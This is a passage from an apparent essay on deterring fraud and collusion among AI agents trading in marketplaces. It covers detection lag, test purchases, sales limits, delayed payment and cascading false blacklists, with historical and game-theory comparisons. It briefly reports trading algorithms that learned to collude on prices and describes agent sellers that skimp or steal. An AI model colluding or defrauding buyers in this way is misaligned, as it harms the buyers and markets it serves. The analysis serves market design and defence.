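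The margins are tiny, and in the laboratory they had no statistically significant effect on cooperation when players could not chat. Players cooperated in 28%, 24% and 23% of periods as the gap between decisions grew from one period to three. When players could chat before the game, they cooperated much more. They then cooperated significantly more often at the middle speed than at the other two, but speed still had a much smaller effect than chat.

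Bigoni and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Friedman and Oprea in which players could see each other's choices exactly. The median rate of cooperation reached 90% when players could adjust their choices almost continuously, but was close to zero when they could adjust only once.

### Which agent markets fit the theorems?

A simple sale doesn't meet the conditions of Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result, because a missing file is a sudden event and the buyer knows who failed to send it. The result fits better when agents from several operators contribute to one product, such as a shared forecast, and can observe only how accurate the whole forecast is. If its accuracy drifts a little every minute, nobody can tell whether one contributor has stopped trying. Measuring each contributor separately helps only if the measures don't mostly rise and fall together.

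Customer reports can resemble the events in Pearce and colleagues' model. Quick reactions can do less harm in a market that punishes sellers for complaints than in one that punishes them for too little praise. A new seller may have no praise in its first minute simply because its customers haven't opened their files yet.

The theorems also assume that players choose strategies they can't improve on, which learning programs may not do. Hadfield and Koh describe simulations in which trading algorithms learned to collude even though they could observe each other only through noisy prices. When aggressive trades happened to lose money, the algorithms learned to avoid them, so they never learned that such trades could be profitable. Buyers therefore can't count on noise and speed to break up a price-fixing ring among agents.

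Human cartels have also found ways to avoid the problem. Producers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to police their cartel by watching the market price. When that failed, they had their trade association collect each firm's sales every month, and a firm that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. Agent marketplaces could also judge each seller separately over a longer period, for honest purposes. But they should be careful about showing the figures to rival sellers, who could use them to enforce a cartel.

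### Shortening the lag

The detection lag includes the time it takes to notice an offence, tell others and get them to act. Merchants needed weeks to send the news. Agents can send it almost instantly, but they may still take days to notice the offence. If buyers need three days to discover that a report is worthless and an hour to spread the news, instant sharing shortens the lag by little more than 1%.

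Test purchases can catch fraud sooner when agents trade quickly. If a seller makes one sale a second and a marketplace tests one sale in 1,000, it tests that seller about every 17 minutes. A test catches fraud only if the marketplace can check the work quickly and the seller can't recognise the test.

Clear offences are worth sharing at once, but failures that may be accidental are better judged in batches. Suppose 1% of an honest seller's deliveries fail by accident, while a seller that skimps fails 10% of the time. If buyers exclude a seller after its first failure, an honest one has a 37% chance of lasting 100 sales. If they wait for 100 sales and exclude sellers with more than five failures, they wrongly exclude fewer than one honest seller in 1,000 and catch 94% of those that skimp.

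But the seller must not see the running total. A seller that knew it had failed only once in 90 deliveries could safely cheat four of the next ten buyers if it expected no accidents. A thief could also rob all 100 buyers in its first batch. The marketplace could prevent this by pausing any seller that misses five deliveries in a row. A thief that delivers nothing could then rob at most 50 buyers. Honest sellers would almost never miss five in a row if their failures were independent, but a network fault could easily cause it, so the pause should be temporary.

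### Limiting losses during the lag

A limit on sales caps how much a seller can steal. If cheating takes a day to discover and a seller may take 100 orders a day, it can steal the payment for at most 100 orders. The limit also stops a thief from selling much faster than an honest seller could. An honest seller that wants to grow could post a larger stake for a higher limit. The limit has to apply to each operator, not each wallet.

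Buyers can protect themselves without knowing who the operator is. A buyer's agent can cap its total payments for unchecked deliveries across all sellers. With a cap of 50, it can lose at most 50 before it has to check, no matter how many wallets the thief uses. The cap is less useful when the agent can't judge the work.

Delayed settlement holds back the seller's payment for a fixed time. Suppose a seller expects to stay for ten days, so fraud is deterred only if buyers discover it within 2.2 days, but they take five days. If the marketplace holds each payment for three days and freezes any it still holds when the fraud is discovered, the seller keeps only the first two days' payments. This cuts the effective lag to two days, which is short enough to deter the fraud.

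Delaying payment works if honest sellers that leave still receive what they have earned. It doesn't help with sellers that are impatient for money, because the delay makes honest work less attractive by as much as it reduces the gain from theft. It also ties up working capital. A seller that completes 100 jobs a day at a cost of 8 each has to finance 2,400 of work while it waits three days for payment.

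### When mistakes spread instantly

Quick sharing also spreads false accusations. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* describes an eleventh-century example. Sumhun ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader staying in Sicily, had asked an associate in Fustat to pay two of his creditors there. The associate didn't, and the creditors condemned Sumhun in letters to people around the Mediterranean, which he complained had "reached everyone". By his account he was suffering for someone else's failure, and he could respond only by sending letters of his own, which travelled no faster than theirs.

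Agents can accuse a seller automatically, but a false accusation may stand until a person corrects it. A seller that makes one sale a second, at a profit of 2 per sale, loses 7,200 in profit for every hour that a shared blacklist wrongly names it.

The damage is worse if agents treat one another's decisions as evidence. Suppose 1,000 buyers' agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly deciding that an honest seller has cheated. If each relies only on its own experience, the seller loses an average of one buyer. If every agent drops a seller once two others have, two mistakes drive away all the buyers, and the chance of at least two mistakes is about 26%.

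A mistaken exclusion can also be self-fulfilling. If a seller's suppliers stop dealing with it, it can't deliver to its customers, who then truthfully report that it took their money and sent nothing.

Something loosely similar happened in the stock market during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The joint report by two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, describes a large automated sell order whose pace depended on trading volume, not price. During 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 futures contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trading made the market look busy although few others were willing to buy. Futures trading then paused for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

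The comparison is limited because the crash involved prices, not accusations. Buyers could also profit by correcting a price that was too low, whereas if all agents have stopped buying from an excluded seller, none may notice that it is honest. But a thousand agents copying one another's exclusions likewise make it seem that there is much more evidence than there is.

A registry can reduce this risk by excluding a seller only after several first-hand reports of failed trades. If exclusion required independent reports from ten of the 1,000 agents, the chance of a mistaken exclusion would fall to less than one in a million. However, a real thief could then rob ten buyers before being excluded. As with majority votes, the protection is much weaker if the agents share a model.

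The marketplace also has to decide whether to stop a seller's trade while it checks an accusation. Stopping costs an honest seller 2 per sale, while letting the trade continue allows a thief to take 10 per sale. If the marketplace weighs those losses equally, it should stop the trade only if the chance of guilt is above one in six. Often it can avoid the choice by letting the seller keep trading but holding its payments in escrow. A thief then gets nothing from new sales, and an honest seller only has to wait for its money. But a seller with no reserves may be unable to pay for its next job, so the marketplace would have to finish the check quickly or release part of the money.
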